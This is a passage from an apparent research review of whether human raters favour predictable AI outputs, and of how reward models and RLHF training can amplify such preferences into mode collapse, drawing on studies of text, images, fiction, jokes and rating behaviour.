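The reasoning models' stories were less predictable, yet readers chose them 55.2% of the time. This wasn't significantly more than half, but it gives no sign of a preference for predictable writing. Readers' choices were most strongly associated with sentence length (correlation −0.59). The shorter a reasoning model's sentences were relative to the other model's, the more readers preferred its story. A base model's probabilities might reflect sentence length only weakly, so a study that measured only those probabilities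 could easily miss what readers were responding to. But this study had seven readers and compared different models in every pair, so it can't rule out a typicality bias as large as the one Zhang and colleagues report.

Fradkin and colleagues' model of the Arena votes controls for accuracy, length, formatting and persistent differences between the 105 AI models that wrote the answers, but it doesn't include predictability. Because the votes come from public data releases, researchers could add each answer's log-likelihood under a base model and estimate α from well over 100,000 human comparisons, while controlling for most of what the HelpSteer test left out.

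## Where raters do not favour the most typical output

Two older studies had people rate text of widely varying probability, and both found that ratings rise with predictability but fall when text becomes too predictable. The HelpSteer estimates cannot capture this fall because they assume that equal increases in an answer's log-likelihood always add equal amounts to its rating. If that held everywhere, and quality made no difference, raters would most favour the most predictable text a model can write.

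### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (not the team that proposed typicality bias) gave GPT-2 the first 20 words of news articles and had it write the next 30 tokens. Every continuation was the same length, so length could not affect the ratings. They chose 100 continuations across a wide range of probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

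Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 for the whole continuation, or −1.9 per token, and then fell. The team called this decline the likelihood trap. One prompt began an article about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −74 read like ordinary sports reporting, while one with −14 soon repeated the prompt's opening sentence word for word. At the other extreme, a continuation of a different prompt with a log-likelihood of −229 consisted mostly of garbled names.

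The study's evidence that ratings fall is stronger than its evidence for where the fall begins. Its curve has only 20 points, each an average over five continuations, and raters often disagreed. In a separate check with five raters per task, agreement measured by kappa was 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The fall itself is consistent with earlier work in machine translation and image captioning, where researchers had noticed that searching harder for the most probable output eventually makes the output worse.

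Another of the team's experiments shows that log-likelihood does not fully explain raters' preferences. The researchers paired continuations that had the same total log-likelihood under GPT-2, one from ordinary sampling and the other from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words. Raters clearly preferred the low-temperature continuations.

### A middling amount of information

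Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation for the trap. They measure the information in a text by its negative log-likelihood, so less predictable text carries more information. Too much information makes text hard to process and too little makes it dull, so they expect people to find text most human-like when its information is close to the entropy, the average for text of that kind. A rater with this taste would favour text that is typical in the information-theoretic sense and mark down the most probable text.

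To test this, the researchers used a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories and another model trained to summarise news. Each model wrote texts by several methods, from always taking the most probable word to sampling at random, and the researchers mixed in texts by human writers. Five people rated 200 examples for each method and task on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 sampled texts. Stories whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than those outside that range, and the lowest-rated stories mostly contained far too little information.

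This tests only half the hypothesis. Fewer than 5% of the texts carried more information than the favoured range, so the result mainly confirms that people dislike text that is too predictable. Raters also scored the stories only on fluency and naturalness, so a dull story in natural English could get full marks.

Both studies used language models from around 2019, whose most probable outputs often repeated themselves endlessly. People who rate today's chat assistants seldom see such text, so recent preference data may not include the kind of answers for which ratings fell.

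### How a straight line can hide the fall

A regression can find a positive slope even if ratings fall at high likelihoods, provided that most of the texts lie below the peak. As an invented example, suppose that an answer's reward depends on its log-likelihood per token, ℓ, as

r = −0.5 (ℓ + 1)².

The reward is highest at ℓ = −1 and falls on both sides:

| ℓ | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
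| Reward | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

With the same raters, the slope of the best straight line depends on which answers are in the dataset. If equal numbers of answers lie at −2, −1.5 and −1, the slope is 0.5, close to the HelpSteer estimates of α. That line predicts that moving an answer from −1 to −0.5 would raise its reward by 0.25, but the move would actually lower it by 0.125. The slope is zero if the answers lie at −1.5, −1 and −0.5, and −0.5 if they lie at −1, −0.5 and 0.

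More generally, if r = −k(ℓ − m)², with its peak at m, and the answers' ℓ values are spread symmetrically around their average ℓ̄, the slope is 2k(m − ℓ̄). A linear α therefore averages over the answers in one dataset, so it can be too low for unpredictable answers and too high, or even have the wrong sign, for very predictable ones.

In the GPT-2 study, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues estimated that less than 0.5% of the model's samples were more probable than the turning point. However, they found that this share depended heavily on the prompt and could be nearly half for some prompts. A single turning point probably doesn't fit all requests, and the figure of −1.9 per token can't be applied to HelpSteer, where the likelihoods come from much larger base models.

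Adding a squared log-likelihood term to the HelpSteer regression would be an easy way to check for a curve. A clearly negative coefficient on that term would suggest that the preference for predictable answers weakens as answers become more predictable.

Even a clear fall in ratings would not disprove typicality bias, because the definition holds quality fixed and neither of these studies did. Repetition makes text worse, and that can outweigh the bias. With an α of 0.57, raising the log-probability per token from −2.5 to −0.5 adds 1.14 to the reward, but if the repetition lowers quality by 3, the reward still falls by 1.86. The two studies do refute the simpler claim that more predictable text always gets higher ratings.

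### Prototypical pictures that break the prompt

The image study *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* sets typicality against correctness. In its opening example, the prompt is for an animal beside a pond with exactly one small branch behind it. One picture shows a cockroach with the branch as specified, while the other shows a cat, a far more typical animal, but has the branch wrong.

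The ProtoBias dataset contains 45,400 such pairs. Some contrast an unusual animal or object with a common one, such as a platypus with a dog or a golf cart with a car. Others show people, and in these "prototypical" means the picture fits a social stereotype about religion, nationality or sexual orientation. Language models wrote the descriptions and changed one detail in the prototypical version, such as a number, a colour or a position. Three image generators drew the pictures, and two other AI models checked each one against its own description. The correct and incorrect pictures scored almost the same on automatic measures of visual quality.

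The researchers then ran automatic metrics on the 900 pairs that their six human raters had judged. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each judge preferred the correct picture.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| *Metrics trained on human preferences* | | | |
| PickScore | 32 | 34 | 31 |
| HPSv2 | 25 | 38 | 38 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 48 | 62 |
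| *Metrics not trained on ratings* | | | |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| BLIPv2Score | 33 | 39 | 43 |
| *General AI model as judge* | | | |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 51 | 54 |

A metric that did not detect the wrong detail would choose at random and be right about half the time. PickScore was right only about a third of the time, so something about the prototypical pictures raised their scores. ImageReward's results for animals and people are close to chance and could come from failing to detect the detail.

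The human result shows that people can reward an atypical output when it is correct and they can check it. It doesn't show what they would do without guidance, because the instructions told them to judge only how well each picture fit the prompt, and expressly not to prefer one for being common, attractive or prototypical. Someone asked which picture is better might well choose the cat. The pictures in a pair also differed in correctness, so a small bias towards typical pictures would rarely have changed the outcome. To measure that bias, researchers would need pairs in which both the cockroach and the cat have exactly one branch behind them.

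PickScore's preference for prototypes may not come from the people whose choices trained it, because CLIPScore was not trained on ratings and did about as badly. CLIPScore's underlying model, CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions and could have picked up a preference for common subjects from those. PickScore and HPSv2 use a larger version of CLIP and did about as well as CLIPScore or somewhat better. ImageReward did 9 to 19 points better than BLIPv2Score, although the study lists the same underlying model for both. Training on human preferences seems, if anything, to have reduced the problem, but this comparison is rough because the metrics also differ in size and training.

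### Expert and lay readers of fiction

Fiction has no right answer, unlike a prompt that asks for one branch, so readers have to decide for themselves what is good. Their training seems to affect how they respond to stock phrasing.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared pairs of passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. In each pair, a writer trained at a leading American creative-writing programme wrote one passage and an AI model wrote the other. The judges were 28 of these writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other readers with a college education. None of the judges knew who had written which passage.

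At first the AI models had only instructions and a few examples. The published odds ratios imply that at this stage the trained writers preferred the AI passage for its quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. The more strongly a detection program identified a passage as AI-written, the less the trained writers liked it. Stylistic features, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers did not rate such passages lower.

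Another part of the study suggests that clichés were not what general readers liked. The researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, which removed most of the detectable AI style, including the clichés. If general readers had liked the earlier passages for their stock phrasing, the new ones should have done worse, but general readers chose the AI passage 70% of the time. The trained writers now chose it 58% of the time. The extra training probably improved the passages in other ways too, so the study can't isolate the effect of clichés.

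*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with a similar split. Ordinary readers sometimes preferred AI texts even to Shakespeare, while literary experts favoured professional writers. Its own analysis identified a group of mostly lay readers who valued readability and a varied vocabulary. Valuing readability could lead them to prefer predictable text, but a varied vocabulary should make text less predictable.

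*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the novelty of wording directly, which none of the research above did. In the study, 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and from AI models. They judged whether each of thousands of expressions made sense, suited its context and was novel. An expression counted as creative if it passed all three tests. The researchers also measured how predictable each expression was, based on how often its word sequences appeared in the models' training text.

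Expressions that were one standard deviation less predictable had about twice the odds of counting as creative. About 91% of judgements on the least predictable quarter still did not find the expression creative, but the writers called only about 7% of all expressions novel. In text by the two open models that the researchers studied most closely, rarer expressions were also less likely to suit their context, while human writing showed no such pattern. A rater who marks down unusual wording in an AI answer may therefore often be right.

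Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether novelty predicts which of two passages people prefer. They had GPT-5 count the novel expressions in each passage and adjusted for length. In 450 comparisons, expert writers tended to prefer the passage with more novel expressions (odds ratio 1.88). In 450 comparisons by Arena's users, the tendency was weaker (1.24) and just short of statistical significance.

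The expert result is hard to interpret because each pair compared a human writer's passage with an AI model's. Human writing contains more creative expressions, but the experts may have preferred it for other reasons. Arena's pairs don't have this problem because AI models wrote both passages. Arena users showed no sign of preferring less novel writing, which is some evidence against a strong typicality bias in creative tasks. However, GPT-5 only partly agreed with professional writers about which expressions are novel, and a passage with novel expressions isn't necessarily improbable.

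### Jokes

Coffee jokes have been the main example of typicality bias, but jokes are good partly because they surprise, so a joke close to the ideal may be far from the average one. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give a funny response to a topic. One topic is a taxi driver who has attained enlightenment, and one response is "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?"

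The researchers took 200 topics from two websites where people vote on responses. For each topic, they chose responses with the most votes, an average number of votes and the fewest votes. They added a popular response to a different topic, a serious reply by GPT-4.1 and jokes by three AI models. Four crowdworkers rated every response from 0 to 4. A novelty score of 0 meant that anyone could think of the response, and the empathy score measured how easily the rater could relate to it.

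| Response | Novelty | Clarity | Empathy | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 2.63 | 3.03 | 2.62 | 2.56 |
| Average votes | 2.32 | 2.57 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| Fewest votes | 2.14 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| Popular response to another topic | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Serious reply | 1.37 | 2.84 | 2.02 | 0.98 |

Crowdworkers rated the most popular jokes as more novel than the least popular ones, the opposite of what would be expected if people simply preferred typical jokes. Other people had cast the popularity votes, so the crowdworkers' own amusement may have affected the novelty scores but not which jokes counted as popular. Responses to the wrong topic were also fairly novel, but hardly anyone found them funny, so novelty alone was not enough.

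Clarity and empathy separated the most popular jokes from the least popular about twice as strongly as novelty did. People seem to have liked an unexpected idea about a situation they recognised. A base model's log-likelihood is a single number for the whole joke, so a familiar situation could raise it while a surprising punchline lowers it. Even a positive α for jokes would not show whether raters had rewarded the familiar situation or the surprising punchline.

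Researchers could examine the punchline's familiarity more directly by comparing jokes with a large collection of existing ones. *Navigating the Joke Space* (Amir, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) did this with a million jokes from Reddit. Three professional comedians rated 480 jokes, most of them by GPT models. The less a joke resembled those in the collection, the more original the comedians tended to find it (a correlation of 0.37). Applying the same measure to pairs of jokes that raters found equally clear and relatable could test whether people choose the one they have heard before.

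## Speed, confidence and agreement in rating data

People classify typical things faster, more confidently and with more agreement. If this typicality gradient carries over to ratings, raters should decide faster, state stronger preferences and agree more when the better answer is also the typical one. Unlike a typicality bias, which affects which answer raters choose, the gradient could still leave them picking the better answer most of the time. The harm would come if developers then gave more weight to quick, confident or unanimous choices.

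This prediction appears untested. Psychologists have studied people's confidence in many kinds of judgement, and machine-learning researchers have used rater agreement, stated preference strength and rating times to train reward models. None of this work measures how typical the AI answers are.

### Confidence follows agreement, even on wrong answers

Koriat and Sorka found that people who classify a disputed item as most others do are faster and more confident. The same holds for questions with a correct answer. In *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (2011), Koriat showed 39 psychology students 40 pairs of line drawings and asked which line in each pair was longer. The students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and went through all the pairs five times. Koriat had used a pilot study to pick some pairs that would mislead most people.

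Although the students did not know what anyone else had answered, their confidence rose with the share of students who gave the more common answer (a correlation of 0.83 across the pairs). Mean confidence was 67 for majority answers and 60 for minority answers. Majority answers took 5.5 seconds and minority answers took 6.2 seconds.

In the first round, most students were right about 32 of the pairs and wrong about the other eight. On the 32 pairs, students were more confident when they were right, with an average correlation of 0.32 between confidence and correctness. On the eight misleading pairs, they were more confident when they were wrong, with a correlation of −0.25. Speed followed a similar pattern. The relationship between confidence and correctness reversed in the same way when 41 other students compared the areas of shapes. Koriat cites earlier studies that found the same reversal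 for general-knowledge questions and guesses at the meaning of foreign words.

These experiments deliberately included misleading items, so they don't show how often confidence misleads in practice. But they suggest that when most raters share a misconception, such as that butter helps a burn, those who prefer the answer repeating it will be surer of their choice than those who know better.

Many ratings are closer to opinions. Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, asked people whether they favoured or opposed statements about social issues. People took longer and felt less certain when their answer differed from the majority's or from their own usual one. According to Koriat, confidence in attitudes depended much more on a person's own consistency than on agreement with others, whereas the two mattered about equally for judgments of line length. A rater's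 settled taste may therefore affect confidence more when choosing between two coffee jokes than when choosing between two factual answers.

Koriat explains all these results with the self-consistency model, in which people are more confident when the considerations that come to mind support the same answer. None of the experiments varied typicality, so they support the prediction about ratings only if raters also agree more when they choose typical answers.

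### Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree

Developers often discard answer pairs on which raters disagree, reasonably assuming that unanimous labels are more accurate. This can favour typical answers. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, each with one typical and one atypical answer. The typical answer is better in half of the pairs, and each rater picks it 80% of the time. The atypical answer is better in the other half, but each rater picks it only 65% of the time.

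A single rater would label the typical answer better in 4,000 pairs of the first kind and 1,750 of the second, or 57.5% of all pairs. Now suppose that three raters judge every pair independently and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts:

| | All three pick the typical answer | All three pick the atypical answer | Raters split, pair discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer is better | 2,560 | 40 | 2,400 |
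| Atypical answer is better | 214 | 1,373 | 3,413 |
| Total | 2,774 | 1,413 | 5,813 |

The typical answer wins 2,774 of the 4,187 remaining pairs, or about 66%. Unanimous verdicts are right 94% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a single rater, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see a large improvement and miss the skew towards typical answers.

Discarding the split votes causes nearly all of the shift. If the developer kept every pair and went with the majority, the typical answer would win 59% of them, and with very many raters its share would fall to the correct 50%. If the developer kept only unanimous pairs, the typical answer's share would rise with the number of raters, and with five raters it would win 74% of the remaining pairs.

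The size of this distortion depends on how well the reward model can detect quality. If it could detect only which answer was typical, it would learn to give typical answers an advantage of 0.30 from a single rater's labels and 0.67 from the unanimous labels. The correct advantage is zero, because typical answers are better than atypical ones as often as they are worse.

A model that could always tell which answer was better would learn a bonus of 1.00 for quality and 0.38 for typicality from the single rater, and 3.01 and 1.15 from the unanimous verdicts. Both bonuses roughly triple, so their relative importance stays the same, but the larger rewards make a KL penalty of fixed weight less effective. Real reward models recognise quality imperfectly, so they should fall between these two cases.

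The example works even if raters are unbiased. Raters might be right less often about atypical answers because they prefer familiar ones, but the same votes would result if typical answers, when they are better, are better by a wider margin. The filter would then remove more of the pairs in which the atypical answer is slightly better.

Real datasets use filters of this kind, though usually weaker ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that proposed typicality bias, report in *Diverging Preferences* that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. It contained about 10,000 samples, while the full set has about 12,000 pairs. HelpSteer2's preferred answers were the more predictable ones 59% of the time. If that figure comes from the filtered release, it could be slightly too high. Researchers could check this with the individual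 ratings that Zhang, Wang and colleagues have published, which include those for the excluded pairs.

In their study, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four ratings for each pair, and in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read 100 of these disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded one or more causes for each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. Filtering out disputed pairs therefore removes many real differences in taste along with the mistakes. It probably removes creative requests especially often, where an unusual answer is most likely to be welcome.

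Some developers remove raters instead of pairs. Coyne notes that projects must decide whether too many unexpected responses should disqualify a rater, and that technical reports often omit some or all of the reasons for such decisions. A rater who likes unusual answers could look unreliable under such a rule.

Removing raters can also change the results considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that inconsistency leans in particular directions rather than being random noise. Their figures concern harm, and it is unknown whether inconsistent raters also differ in how much they like typical answers.

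### Weighting choices by stated strength

Many projects ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. A developer can then give strong preferences more weight in training, or train the reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores. This could favour typical answers even if raters chose them no more often than atypical ones. Suppose typical answers win half of all pairs, but raters call those wins clearer, so they get an average weight of 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the other half. Typical answers would then receive 56% of the total weight.

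Koriat's results suggest that this could happen, but he measured how sure people were, not how large a difference they saw. A rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better. Raters may still confuse certainty with the size of the difference, and use "much better" for choices that merely felt easy.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tests several signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset whose raters marked each preference as slight or clear. The method ranks comparisons by preference strength and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the stronger ones. The paper evaluates the resulting models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, and averages the scores over 30 training runs.

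Ordinary Bradley–Terry training scored 52.6. Ranking by the raters' stated strength of preference scored 53.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ranking by how far the four raters agreed scored 55.6 and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training, so developers have a good reason to use agreement. But the test measures overall accuracy, which also improved in the invented example even as typical answers made up a larger share of the winners.

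### Response time as a sign of strength

Recording response times takes no extra effort from raters, and people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Most methods that use response times rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. It describes a choice between A and B as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total fluctuates at random but drifts towards the option the person prefers, at a speed *v* equal to the difference in reward. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper barrier at *a*, and B when it reaches a lower barrier at −*a*. More cautious people have barriers further from zero, so they decide more slowly and more consistently.

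The model implies two formulas:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*)

The formula for choices is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 2*av*. In the formula for time, tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the preference gets stronger. With barriers at 1 and −1, the formulas give these values, where time has no particular unit:

| Drift *v* | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time |
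|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 69% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The second row matches the two coffee jokes, whose rewards differ by 0.8. The last two rows show why response times can help. People with drifts of 2 and 4 would both choose A nearly every time, so their choices would hardly distinguish them, but the person with a drift of 4 would decide about twice as fast.

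In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this idea in a program that has limited time to find a person's favourite option by repeatedly offering them two to choose between. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals *v*/*a*. For the coffee jokes this is 0.38/0.95, or 0.4. They fitted the model to three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated the program's questions. The program made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

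*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the approach to more complex reward models, including neural networks. Its training method is designed so that small errors in the estimated average time have little effect on the learned rewards. The method did better than training on choices alone in a test with computer-generated pictures, but the researchers simulated both the choices and the times using the drift-diffusion model itself, with the picture metric PickScore as the true reward. The test therefore can't show whether real raters' times contain the information the method needs.

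A later paper, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), proves that response times make it possible to recover a population's average preference when raters differ, even if each one is anonymous and makes only one choice. Choices alone aren't enough, because a mild preference and a strong one produce the same vote. The proof assumes that all raters are equally cautious. The method also worked on simulated data and on real choices between payments at different times.

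Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a reward model that has to adapt to a new person from a few examples. They prove that a simple version can fail even with unlimited choices to learn from, and that adding response times solves the problem in theory.

Rating times are harder to interpret for AI answers because raters have to read the answers first. Kaufmann and colleagues tested recorded rating times on MultiPref, comparing times only within the same rater and among texts of similar length. The reward model trained using these times scored 47.2 on RewardBench 2, well below one trained the ordinary way and no better than one trained with the comparisons ranked at random (47.7). The researchers suspect the times were misleading because they included time spent answering further questions and justifying choices.

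Rating time also depends on how much there is to take in. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025), five people ranked pairs of traffic simulations. They took 0.7 seconds on average when a scene had one road user and 42.1 seconds when it had 80. Unfamiliar wording could slow raters in a similar way. Suppose that raters prefer one answer 69% of the time in each of two pairs, but take twice as long over the pair with unusual wording. Li and colleagues' formula would estimate a difference of 0.4 for the ordinary pair and 0.2 for the unusual one.

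Slow reading alone would shrink the estimated difference whichever answer won, so it would not favour typical answers. They would be favoured only if raters were faster when choosing the typical answer of a pair than when choosing the atypical one. Koriat and Sorka found something similar in categorisation, where people were faster to say yes to more typical items and slower to say no to them.

The basic drift-diffusion model predicts that, for a given person and pair, the average response time is the same whichever option the person chooses. Koriat's line experiment contradicts this prediction: the students' rarer answers took 7.3 seconds on average and their more frequent ones 5.4. The model can produce this gap if a person's drift varies from one occasion to the next, but assuming a fixed drift would lead to misinterpreting some slow choices.

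Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times. MultiPref is an exception and would allow a first test of the gradient. Researchers could measure each answer's log-likelihood under a base model, then check whether raters agree more and report clear preferences more often when the more predictable answer wins. They would need to account for length and, as far as possible, quality. The recorded times would be less useful because they include much more than the decision.

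## How reward models and training pass on or add to the bias

In HelpSteer, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival got the higher helpfulness score about 59% of the time. Even if typicality bias caused all of that advantage, the preference would be mild. Yet an assistant asked for a joke five times may tell the same coffee joke every time. Zhang and colleagues argue that training can turn a mild preference into this kind of repetition, and they derive a formula for the effect.

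### From a mild preference to a narrow model

RLHF searches for the answer probabilities that give the highest average reward after the KL penalty. For one request, it tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability, r(y) is the reward, and the sums cover every possible answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof of which probabilities are best. With Zhang and colleagues' reward formula added at the end, the argument has four steps:

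1. Making answer y slightly more probable changes the total at a rate of r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β.
2. At the maximum, this rate is the same for every answer. If it weren't, moving some probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would increase the total.
3. Solving for the probability gives π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1.
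4. With typicality bias, r(y) equals r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y). The factor exp(r(y)/β) then contains π_ref(y) to the power α/β, which combines with the π_ref(y) already there.

The result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally good answers keep their relative probabilities. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the answers that were already most probable become even more probable relative to the rest. Lowering a model's temperature has the same effect.

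Suppose the starting model knows five equally good coffee jokes and tells them with probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. With α at 0.57, as in HelpSteer, and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7. Raising each probability to the power 6.7 and rescaling gives the most likely joke a probability of 73% and the least likely 0.05%. The chance of hearing the same joke twice in a row rises from 22.5% to 58%.

To become as probable as the top joke, the last joke would need an advantage in true quality of 0.74, enough for unbiased raters to choose it 68% of the time. Without typicality bias, it would need an advantage of only 0.11, enough for them to choose it 53% of the time.

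*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that the KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. But the probability can still be very small. A user would have to ask for a joke about 2,000 times, on average, to get the last of the five. The strength of the penalty matters as much as the strength of the bias. With β at 1, γ is only 1.57 and the top joke reaches 36%.

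### A mismatch of units

The 73% is almost certainly too high, because the published α applies to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of *n* tokens, the exponent should therefore be 1 + α/(*n*β), which is 1.38 for 15-token jokes and 1.03 for 200-token answers.

The table applies each exponent to the five jokes. Its figures are rough calculations from the published α and don't appear in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

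| | Before training | Units ignored (γ = 6.7) | 15 tokens (γ = 1.38) | 200 tokens (γ = 1.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 30% | 73% | 34% | 30% |
| Second | 25% | 21% | 26% | 25% |
| Third | 20% | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Fourth | 15% | 0.7% | 13% | 15% |
| Fifth | 10% | 0.05% | 7% | 10% |
| Chance that two answers are the same | 22.5% | 58% | 24% | 23% |

With the units corrected, the bias hardly changes which of the five jokes a user hears, because the jokes are almost equally predictable per token. At 15 tokens each, the first and the last differ by only 0.07 per token, so a rater who prefers predictable wording has little reason to favour one over the other. The bias could still have a large effect on what kind of answer the model gives, because answers to real requests differ more. In the matched HelpSteer pairs, the standard deviation of the difference was about 0.6.

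Suppose 5% of a model's answers to some request are formulaic, and the other 95% are fresher, equally good and less predictable by 0.6 per token. The formulaic answers then earn an extra reward of 0.34. At a β of 0.1, this multiplies their odds by about 30 and raises their share from 5% to 62%, whatever the length of the answers. The published α is therefore large enough to push a model towards formulaic answers in general, but too small to explain why a model would settle on one joke out of several that are equally formulaic.

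Refitting the HelpSteer regression with whole-answer totals and a control for length would give an α in the units that the formula needs.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples also fits the formula imperfectly. Among equally good answers, the formula predicts collapse onto the one that is most probable under the starting model. When the researchers repeatedly asked a model to name a US state, the answer was California 95% of the time, but New York was the most common state name in their count from a large collection of training text. Mentions of New York City may have inflated that count, and word counts don't show how a base model would answer the question, so this is only a hint that something else affects which answer the model collapses onto.

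### Training exaggerates any preference

RLHF can narrow a model's answers even if raters have no typicality bias. Suppose the mugging joke and the espresso joke start out equally probable, and 69% of raters choose the mugging joke because it is funnier. The difference in reward is then 0.8. With β at 0.1, the formula in step 3 multiplies its odds by exp(8), or about 3,000, and the trained model tells the mugging joke 99.97% of the time.

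Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that training can add bias even when the reward model is perfect. Without a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model, an answer that 51% of people prefer gets all the probability. With the penalty, the trained model also takes on the starting model's leanings. They call the extreme case of this bias preference collapse. Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that each answer's probability matches the share of people who would prefer it. In tests on two small models, this brought the models' answers 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences.

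This exaggeration can turn a 59% preference into a 97% one, which makes a small typicality bias more serious. It also magnifies preferences for length or bullet points, and real differences in quality, so a narrow range of answers is weak evidence that raters favoured typical ones.

Training can also narrow a model's range of answers when all the acceptable answers earn the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, even the ideal solution tends to concentrate on a few of them. This is partly because equal rewards leave the ratios between correct answers unchanged, so an answer that was rare compared with the others before training remains so.

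Real training also relies on random samples, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that chance alone can determine which output a model comes to favour. The paper tested GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a toy problem with several equally correct tokens. Even when these tokens started out equally probable, the model collapsed onto a single token in each of the five runs. It was the same token in three runs and a different one in each of the other two. A token that happens to be sampled more often early in training gets more reinforcement, which makes it more likely to be sampled again.

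When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the collapse was faster and more predictable, and favoured the more probable token. A model could settle on its most typical joke in the same way, simply because that joke was more probable at the start. This would explain collapse onto a single joke better than the corrected α does, although nobody has tested it with jokes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes earn less. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study of planning tasks, likewise found that diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty. Adding one preserved some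 of the base model's diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems.

Preference training can cause another kind of collapse. Its objective depends on the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, so it hardly penalises a change that affects both equally. *ECHO* (2026) found that such a change can build up inside a model until one token becomes more probable than the tokens the base model would have predicted. The model's writing then collapses, even though it can still tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Across training runs, accuracy at this task had a correlation of −0.78 with an outside judge's assessment, so a developer who monitored only that accuracy could miss the damage.

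### Where models lose their variety

If biased ratings were the main cause of mode collapse, models should lose most of their variety when they are trained on preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They gave requests from 15 tasks to 13 versions of the model, sampled 16 answers to each request, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

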